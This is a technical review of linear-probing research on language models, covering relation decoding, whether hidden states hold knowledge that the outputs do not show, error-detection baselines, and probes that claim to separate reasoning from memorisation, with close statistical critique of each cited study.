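Here W is the average Jacobian, b collects the constant terms, and β (2.25 for GPT-J) corrects for measured slopes that are too shallow. The model's own output step then converts the predicted state into a token. The method fits no weights to labels, so it has much less room to memorise than a trained probe, and it can predict any object in the vocabulary.

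Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT-J, using only facts that the model stated correctly. For almost half of the relations, the linear map's first choice matched the model's for more than 60% of subjects. The same method did much worse on the subjects' starting vectors, so the early layers must add information that the name alone doesn't provide. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The model apparently gets from the company's name to the answer by a non-linear route, whereas in the invented biographies the facts weren't available from the name.

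The maps also work as interventions. To make GPT-J treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, Hernandez and colleagues added

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to his hidden state, where o and o′ are the final states for "trumpet" and "guitar" (in practice they used an approximate inverse). For the relations they examined in detail, this changed the answer about as often as replacing the whole state with that of a real guitarist. The maps that predicted the model's answers best also tended to produce the most successful edits, with a correlation of 0.84.

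Rohweder and colleagues found that linear maps decode some relations much better than others. On OLMo-3-7B, the maps agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. To investigate why, they built a similar map from the prompt "… is known for", without using any relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked. A relation therefore seems easy to decode when the subject's name readily evokes the answer, which fits the results on invented people. The number of training documents that mention both subject and object was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.46.

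Gender is an exception. People aren't usually known for it, but the map does well because there are only two possible answers. In other cases, the hidden state may represent the wrong subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the "known for" map ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" near the top, apparently because of the rabbi Henry Sobel. A probe for Barry Sobel's occupation could fail for this reason even if the model had memorised it.

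Even a successful map may not represent a single relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applied each map to the subjects of other relations and concluded that the maps extract broad properties shared by many relations. Rohweder and colleagues found something similar with 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The map for capitals got 12 right. When they replaced its subject-dependent part, βWs, with the one from the map for largest cities, it still got 12 capitals right. The constant part seems to determine which city the map outputs, although by itself it got none right. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) adds that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation, so a failure with one prompt shouldn't count as a general result.

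### Following facts through training

Recent studies have also used probes to track facts as models learn to reason with them. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on invented facts about 1,000 entities and on questions that combined several facts. One task was to say which of three people was tallest. The training data included the individual facts about every entity but combined questions about only 900 of them, leaving the other 100 for testing.

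Pengmei and colleagues designed two probes. A fact probe reads the state at each entity's name and predicts the value being compared, such as the person's height. An answer probe reads the state at the end of the question and predicts who is tallest. Comparing the two over training could show whether a model fails because it hasn't retrieved the heights or because it hasn't compared them. However, they present results across layers and training steps only for the answer probe. Its accuracy rose gradually through the layers in models that answered directly, but was high at every layer in models trained to write the heights first. Pengmei and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the heights already being in the text.

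On questions that required following two facts in sequence, models that answered directly got 0% right for the held-out entities, while models that wrote down the intermediate entity got 100%. So training on the individual facts was not enough for a model to combine them internally. A fact probe could help show where the failure occurs, provided the researchers also compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value.

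In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2's training data, hidden states and answers. The training data is public, so they could count how often entities occurred in it. They then wrote multiple-choice questions about frequent entities and about entities that occurred exactly once. They report that linear probing of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 84% on the entities seen once, while the model's answers scored 54%. They conclude that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express.

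These two numbers aren't comparable. The 84% is the average probability that the probe assigned to correct answers, and a probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.84, right or wrong, would get the same score. Ye, Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier on hidden states that chooses among the four options, which allows a closer comparison:

| Model size and type of question | Model's answers (% correct) | Hidden-state classifier (% correct) |
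|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, frequent entities | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| 7 billion, entities seen once | 53.6 | 75.7 |
| 32 billion, frequent entities | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| 32 billion, entities seen once | 68.2 | 79.4 |
| 7 billion, later events from Wikipedia | 32.9 | 52.9 |
| 7 billion, later events from a news quiz | 33.9 | 34.6 |

The classifier's advantage is largest for entities seen once, and it shrinks from 22 points to 11 in the larger model. But the classifier also leads by 20 points on Wikipedia questions about events after the model's release. Part of that lead may come from question selection, because Ye, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the models had consistently failed to answer without options. Selection doesn't explain why the classifier scored 52.9% when guessing would give 25%. The wording of the questions or options may have given away some answers, and the questions about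 rare entities could have the same weakness.

The scoring also favours the classifier. The classifier is scored only on its top choice, while the model's score is an average over eleven answers, ten of them sampled at random. If a model gives the right option a probability of 54% on every question, it will score about 54% on the sampled answers, even though its top choice is always correct. A fairer comparison would score the model on the option it gives the highest probability.

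## Do hidden states know more than the model says?

Researchers can sometimes get a better answer from a model's hidden states than from its output. One example is the classifier that outscored OLMo 2 on questions about rare entities, although the scoring favoured the classifier. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example. The researchers asked a language model whether Sting, once the singer of The Police, is a police officer. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20. A linear probe on its hidden states gave a 90% probability that "yes" was wrong.

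Some researchers conclude from such cases that models contain knowledge they don't express, or even that they lie. Others argue that probes mostly recover information that the output probabilities already contain. Much of the disagreement arises because studies define the model's output differently.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Liu and colleagues compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate every time, but their lead varied widely. With GPT-J, they led by 0.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions from web searches (62.5% against 61.8%) and by 20.6 points on a collection of true and false claims (71.0% against 50.4%).

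If the models were lying, they should often be confident in a wrong answer while the probe is confident in the right one. This was rare on two of the three sets. It was more common on the true and false claims, but the probe also made more mistakes there. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. On science questions, a weighted average of GPT-J's answers and the probe's was 90.5% accurate, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone. This means the probe did not capture all the information in the model's output.

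Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85 at these tokens, compared with 0.71 at the end of the response. The best baseline based on the model's output used the lowest score that the model gave to any token of the answer, and it reached 0.75.

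They then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some types of question. In one of these types, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once. Picking the most common answer fails on these questions almost by definition, so a large gain over that method means little. A random choice among the 30 answers is the fairer comparison.

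### More than one direction for correctness

A probe that detected truth in general should also work on questions unlike those in its training set. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, which covered trivia, mathematics, sentiment and common-sense reasoning, and tested them on the others. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but the researchers counted a score of 0.4 as 0.6 to allow for reversed directions, so even useless probes would tend to score above 0.5. The probes rarely scored higher than the best output baseline. When they did, the training and test tasks mostly required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

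This comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, because the output baseline needs no training and can't be affected by distribution shift in the same way. The probes did beat the baseline on the tasks they were trained for. The hidden states therefore seem to contain extra information about correctness on each task, but not along a single direction that works for all of them.

An early version of *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed such directions by difference in means, using fifty questions each on science, biology and common misconceptions, and measured the angles between them. In two of three small models, every pair had a cosine below 0.15. By Yang, Saxe and Latham's formula, a cosine of 0.15 gives an error rate of about 38% on the new task when the classes are moderately well separated (k = 2), which isn't much better than guessing. Some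 of the misalignment may be noise, since fifty questions give only a rough estimate of a direction in thousands of dimensions. Comparing directions computed from separate halves of the same benchmark would show how much.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that, on factual questions, hidden states reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Error detectors do well when an answer has little connection to the question, but poorly when a mistake comes from the same recall process as a correct answer, which happens more often with popular topics. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested earlier findings on more realistic statements and confirmed them only in part. Probes had particular difficulty generalising to statements the models had generated themselves.

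### A definition of hidden knowledge

To say that a model contains more knowledge than it expresses, one needs to measure both in the same way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this by ranking possible answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every wrong one and define knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

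This is the AUROC for a single question, apart from the treatment of ties. The scores can come from the model's output or from its hidden states, and hidden knowledge is the difference:

hidden knowledge = K from hidden states − highest K from any output score

They average K over many questions and require the difference to be statistically significant.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It's a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. These are the scores for five of the six candidate answers, based on Google's Gemma-2-9B:

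| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 (lowest) | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The third column is the probability that the model writes this answer. For P(True), the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it's correct, and record the probability it assigns to "True".

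Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. The probability of the answer orders only two pairs correctly, because it ranks "Volvo" above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of the wrong answers, so K = 2/6 = 0.33. P(True) orders three pairs correctly (a tie counts as a failure), so K = 0.5. The probe orders all six correctly, so K = 1. Hidden knowledge is the probe's K minus the higher of the other two, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without P(True), it would have been 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

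Like AUROC, K depends only on the order of the scores, so Gekhman and colleagues would call this perfect knowledge even though the probe gives its top-scoring answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability below 50%. The probe would reject all five candidates if it were used as a true-or-false detector with the usual threshold.

The main experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with up to 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe's training and test sets shared no subjects or objects. K was higher for the probe than for any output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B found a gap of 12.5%. P(True) was always the best output score, and it accounts for Llama's small gap.

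### Correct answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the sampled ones and scored them all with the probe. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the correct answer a probability below 1%. This is the reverse of the result for the invented biographies, where models had memorised facts that probes couldn't decode from a name. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that later stages of training may concentrate probability on one answer and leave other plausible answers with almost none.

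However, the added answer came from a database, while the wrong answers came from the model. The probe might rank the added answer highest for reasons unrelated to its correctness, such as that it names a real car maker and many of the model's answers don't. A useful control would be to add an answer that is correct for a different question of the same type and count how often the probe ranks it highest.

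The practical benefit was modest. The models' standard answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the sample with the highest probability. A perfect chooser would have reached 44.3%, so the probe missed many correct answers that the model did produce. If the samples had always included the correct answer, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

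### A verdict lost at the threshold

Information missing from a model's stated answer can be easy to find in its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion follows from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on argument structures absent from its training set.

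This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge. But the choice between "YES" and "NO", like that between "king" and "queen", depends only on the final hidden state h and the two tokens' stored vectors. The model answers "YES" when this margin is positive:

m = h·(u_YES − u_NO)

The margin alone, which needs no trained probe, had an AUROC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones, but every margin was positive. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 4.1 and an invalid one has 1.8, the margin ranks them correctly, but the model answers "YES" to both.

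When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to about 2.93, a value they fitted on other argument structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins around zero. The probe still led the margin by 0.076 in AUROC, but by only 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. Even in the 4-billion model, though, a probe gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the model got wrong.

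Some of the probe's success was also unrelated to logic. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions rather than judge them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states (0.947 against 0.818). The wrong answers were often unfinished fragments.

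A bad threshold might also explain why GPT-J got only 50.4% of the true and false claims right, though Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed that result. A bad threshold can't explain the findings of Gekhman and colleagues, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the answers and so doesn't change K.

### The output baseline decides much of the result

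Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to several kinds of output information combined. Their results and two others show how a probe's lead changes when the baseline improves:

| Experiment | Weaker baseline | Probe's lead | Stronger baseline | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: true and false claims, GPT-2 XL | Model's answers | 12.4 points | Answers after fine-tuning | −4.0 points |
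| Villuri and colleagues: logic, Qwen3-0.6B | Stated answer | 0.464 AUROC | Margin | 0.076 AUROC |
| Li, Ma and Wang: multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | Combined baseline with the chosen option's text | 0.060 AUROC | The same plus the full response | 0.039 AUROC |

For Li, Ma and Wang, the lead is the improvement from adding hidden states to the baseline.

A common output baseline for multiple-choice questions computes the probability of each option's text after the question and picks the most probable option. In the early version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues compared their correctness direction with this baseline on five models. The direction scored up to 32 points higher on factual tests, and 38 to 52 points higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. However, a correct option can get a low probability under this baseline because it is long or oddly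 worded. Showing the model all the options labelled with letters and comparing the letters' probabilities would avoid this problem, and might reduce the direction's advantage.

Training also affects the comparison, because a probe learns from labelled examples while most output baselines use the model as it is. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions and answers, its answers overtook the original model's probe on two of the three datasets. This comparison is fairer in that both methods receive training, but fine-tuning changes the model, so the result doesn't show what the original model could express.

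Li, Ma and Wang also trained their baseline, which combines the answer, its format and text, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states improved the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B; the table gives the improvements for Llama. On an open task, in which models had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, the improvements were only 0.002 and 0.004.

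The small gains on the open task are weaker evidence than they appear. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, and the same identifiers could occur in both the training and test data. A text classifier could therefore learn from the labels which identifiers were invented, even if the language model lacked that information. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for hidden states to do better.

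The right baseline for a probe therefore depends on the claim. A probe only has to beat the model's normal answers to show that they leave out something the model has computed. Showing that a monitor needs access to hidden states requires a probe that beats the best predictor anyone can build from the output. Studies that support the first claim often appear to contradict studies that reject the second, even when their measurements agree.

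### Removing confidence from the probe's score

A more direct way to compare the two is to ask how much of a probe's score output confidence can account for. If s is the probe's score, ℓ the error it should predict and c the model's uncertainty, the partial correlation is

r(s, ℓ | c) = (r_sℓ − r_sc r_ℓc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_ℓc²))

If the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the error and 0.6 with uncertainty, and uncertainty has a correlation of 0.7 with the error, then the partial correlation between the score and the error, controlling for uncertainty, is only 0.14. Most of the probe's apparent success came from tracking uncertainty.

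*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied a version of this to 14 models, using ranks and controlling for both the highest next-token probability and the length of the hidden state. The controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average (range 43.8% to 75.8%). In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Also controlling for the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, reduced it to 0.211.

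These probes predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, not whether it answered factual questions correctly. The loss is −log p for the token that comes next, so it is closely tied to the output probabilities, and the model's confidence should explain much of it. The 60.3% figure may not hold for factual questions.

Carmichael also tried the probes on question answering. When the probes flagged 20% of answers, they caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a monitor based on output confidence had missed. But flagging 20% of answers at random should catch about one in five of them, so this result alone doesn't show that the probes help.

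### Predicting success before the answer

Some probes predict whether a model will be right before it has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the end of each question and computed a difference-in-means direction between trivia questions that the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. They compared it with a classifier that sees only the text of the question, as encoded by a separate model, and with the confidence that the model states when asked. Both the direction and the text classifier learned only from trivia. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

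| Questions | Direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

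On trivia, the text classifier beat the direction in five of the six models, so much of what the direction detects there could be question difficulty. On other factual questions, the direction usually beat the classifier. The direction probably tracks something like confidence, because questions that a model answered with "I don't know" were at its low end. Stated confidence generally did poorly, but Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence beat the direction on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84).

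On GSM8K, the direction did little or no better than chance. This was at least partly because it transferred poorly from its training data, since hidden states do contain some information about success in mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report reasonable results when they trained and tested a direction on the same dataset, including GSM8K. Orgad and colleagues' probes at the end of the question also reached 0.72 on mathematics after training on it.

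Word problems may also be harder to predict in advance because the model still has to work through several steps, any of which can go wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes became less accurate when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length. In one comparison, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a non-linear probe reached 0.76, so some of the information remained in a form the linear probe couldn't use. But non-linear probes did even worse than linear ones at predicting the model's exact success rate.

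Linear probes can succeed on some tasks that need more than recall. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. But prompt length is only a rough measure of difficulty. In Villuri and colleagues' writing task, four simple features related to difficulty, including the number of premises, outperformed every probe that ran before the answer.

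Hidden states also improve on predictions made from the prompt more in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four prompt-based baselines. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state improved predictions of correctness by about 3 points or less on a new set of 784 questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, it added 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions, and a probe moved between datasets without retraining kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model gave nearly the same result. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

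Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only responses that hadn't stated an answer by then. Kirin added this restriction after finding that 56% of responses in an earlier test had already given the correct conclusion in the text the probe read.

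Across questions, the new probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. On a second set of 1,164 questions, those probabilities and a few facts about each question predicted success about as well as the hidden states. But when one response to a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which the question's difficulty can't explain. The visible reasoning may explain much of it, since a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. On GSM8K the comparison was inconclusive because the model solved around 95% of the problems, leaving few wrong answers to compare.

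## Can a probe tell recall from reasoning?

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. A model asked for 17 × 24 may multiply the numbers or repeat a result it saw in training. The difference matters for benchmarks because a model that has memorised the test questions may fail on new ones. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a direction in hidden states that separates questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring memory. Such a claim is hard to verify because the labels describe the kind of question asked, and researchers usually don't know how the model answered it.

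### The reasoning direction

Hong and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction, r, which points from memory questions towards reasoning questions. They used the hidden state at the last token of each question, just before the model begins its answer. The questions came from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | Reasoning |
| MGSM | Similar problems in ten other languages | Reasoning |
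| PopQA | Facts about people, places and things | Memory |
| C-Eval (humanities part) | Chinese exam questions | Memory |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten-option questions in 14 subjects | Varies by question |

For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o gave each question a reasoning score from 0 to 1, and questions above 0.5 counted as reasoning.

Hong and colleagues tested four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. In all eight models, the hidden states for reasoning questions mostly pointed along r and those for memory questions mostly pointed away from it, especially in the middle layers. In three of the families, tuning hardly changed the pattern, which suggests that the direction already existed after pretraining. Programming problems, which the researchers expected to require both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the two groups.

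Within MMLU-Pro, questions that GPT-4o scored higher also tended to have hidden states further along r. The rank correlation between score and position along r was 0.840 for Llama 3 8B and 0.752 for Mistral 7B, where 1 would mean that both measures put the questions in the same order.

### Steering towards memory or reasoning

Hong and colleagues then added αr to the states of all the question's tokens at one layer. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions, and chose its size on validation data. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after steering:

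| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
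| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases. The average gain was 7.8 points on the two halves of MMLU-Pro but only 2.0 points on the other benchmarks.

The experiments included no comparison with random directions, but the sign of α mattered. In a further experiment, a positive α helped on GSM8K and a negative α helped on the memory half of MMLU-Pro, which would be surprising if any disturbance had the same effect. However, a direction that represented "this is a maths problem" could also produce this pattern by making the model more likely to write out calculations. The models could write at most 200 tokens, so steering may have helped partly by letting them finish more answers within that limit.

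Another experiment used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and whose hidden states lay on the side of the boundary that didn't match GPT-4o's score. Steering the states to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Accuracy couldn't fall, because the experiment included only questions the model had answered incorrectly, and random guessing among ten options would give 10%.

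### One dataset for each label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, set out to show how a probe for reasoning can succeed for the wrong reason. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for each traditional type of reasoning:

| Benchmark | Task | Supposed type | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | Deduction | 4 |
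| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | Induction | 4 |
| αNLI | Choosing the best explanation of two observations | Abduction | 2 |

In Qwen3-14B, linear probes at the last token of the prompt were near chance in the early layers and reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. The prompts all ended with the same words, so the last token started with the same vector every time, and any difference between the prompts, including their format, could reach it only through attention. Accuracy could therefore rise across layers even if the model wasn't gradually working out which type of reasoning to use.

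Sahoo and colleagues then fitted a linear model that predicted each hidden state from the question's source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the hidden states and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that the original separation was entirely due to format.

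That conclusion doesn't follow, because the dataset and the label are the same thing under two names. Leaving aside the other two features and a small penalty in the regression, the best prediction from the dataset's identity is the dataset's average state, so the remainder is

h − μ(dataset)

Suppose a state has a single coordinate, with values 4 and 6 for two LogiQA questions and 0 and 2 for two ARC questions. The averages are 5 and 1, and subtracting them leaves −1 and 1 for both datasets, so nothing distinguishes them any more. In general, the subtraction gives every class the same average state, and as the LEACE proof showed, no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess. Subtracting each language's average would do the same to a probe that distinguished English from French. Accuracy was therefore bound to fall to chance whether or not Qwen3 represents types of reasoning.

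Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for the dataset's identity may remove genuine information, and suggest repeating the analysis without that control. This wouldn't solve the problem, because the benchmarks would still differ in topic and vocabulary. Controlling for response length is also questionable, because length may depend on how the model reasons.

Their other comparisons don't settle the matter either. When they left out αNLI, so that every question had four options, the probe was still almost perfect. The number of options can't be the whole explanation, but topic, wording and reasoning could each still contribute. They also report that a classifier using only the number of options scored 33.3%. Something probably went wrong in that test, because the classifier should have scored 66.7% by recognising all the two-option questions and guessing one type for the rest.

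The steering experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. It used at most 15 questions that the model had previously got wrong. Steering from one supposed type of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

With 15 questions, the gap is about one extra correct answer. To get p below 0.05, the chosen direction would have had to beat all 20 random ones. The experiment is more useful for interpreting Hong and colleagues' result on 184 questions. If random directions can correct almost a third of a model's errors, even on questions with fewer options, their rise from 0 to 21% means little without the same control.

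Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they treat as only slightly above the 33.3% expected by chance. But with several hundred responses, the difference is about five standard errors. The questions' topics may explain it, but the result isn't evidence that the model reasons in the same way about all the questions.

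The study therefore shows that using one dataset per label can't separate format from reasoning type, though a difference between reasoning types may still exist.

Interventions alone don't remove this confound. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) compared 30 factual questions with 30 reasoning tasks based on linguistics olympiad puzzles. Disabling the components associated with recall sharply reduced factual accuracy but left reasoning intact, and disabling those associated with reasoning did the opposite. The two sets of questions therefore depend on different parts of the model, but this could also be because they concern different subjects. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) has a similar limitation, because the problems that had leaked into the training data and the clean ones came from different benchmarks. Interventions on certain layers of Qwen2.5 models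 affected answers to the leaked problems, while accuracy on the clean benchmark stayed at 70%.

### What the reasoning score measures

Hong and colleagues partly escape this objection. Their memory questions include English and Chinese, with and without answer options, so no single feature of that kind explains the separation. The correlation within MMLU-Pro is stronger evidence still, because every question there is multiple choice. However, GPT-4o didn't score the questions freely. Its instructions contained these rules:

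| Feature of the question | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Contains numbers or percentages | +0.5 |
| Each calculation step required | +0.3 |
| Requires converting units | +0.2 |
| Answer appears word for word in science textbooks | −0.4 |

A question with a number and one calculation step scores 0.8, so it counts as reasoning. The instructions assign 0 to inference from humanities knowledge, the same score as pure recall. One example in the instructions is a legal question described as requiring several steps of reasoning, but it scores 0.35 and counts as memory.

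A direction that detected numbers in the text could therefore produce a correlation as high as the one reported. Suppose the scores are evenly spread, half the questions contain numbers, and those are exactly the ones above 0.5. A detector that outputs only "numbers" or "no numbers" would then have a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with the scores. Real questions don't divide this neatly, and the projections in Hong and colleagues' data also rise gradually with the score. But questions that require more calculation probably contain more numbers too.

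Three of the researchers scored 100 questions, and their average correlated at 0.851 with GPT-4o's scores. They followed the same rules as GPT-4o, so the correlation confirms that GPT-4o applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules measure reasoning.

Computing the correlation separately for questions with and without numbers would help, as would comparing it with a word-count classifier's. One could also test the direction on questions where the cues conflict with the type of question, such as "Who won the 1998 World Cup?", which contains a number but requires memory, or logic puzzles without numbers.

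Even if the direction passed these tests, it might represent whether a question requires recall or reasoning rather than which one the model uses. The experiment that comes closest to testing the model's own method uses GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, made by changing the numbers and other details. Steering away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on these variants than on GSM8K, where slight steering raised accuracy a little. Hong and colleagues infer that the models may have memorised some of GSM8K. Because the two benchmarks share a format, this is a much better comparison than PopQA against GSM8K. But nobody established which problems the models had memorised, and the variants may be harder. Comparing the variants with only the 100 original problems would be a fairer test.

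### Correct sums beneath memorised errors

Training a model on wrong answers makes recall easier to identify, because correct reasoning won't produce them. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had answers that were wrong in every digit. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143, when the sum is 5485.

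The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabelled problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After about 5,000 steps, it began to memorise those wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then looked for the correct sum in the hidden states of the finished model. They applied the logit lens at the equals sign, to see which first digit each layer favoured on the mislabelled problems:

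| Layer | Correct first digit | Memorised first digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 50% | about 10% |
| 3 | about 0% | about 100% |

The model apparently starts to compute the correct answer and then replaces it with the memorised one. The study used the logit lens in preference to a trained probe because a probe could learn which first digits go together and reach 50% accuracy even if the model did no addition. That figure also suggests a limit to the study's result, because adding only the first digits and ignoring any carry gives the right first digit about half the time. The model may therefore not have finished the sum at layer 2.

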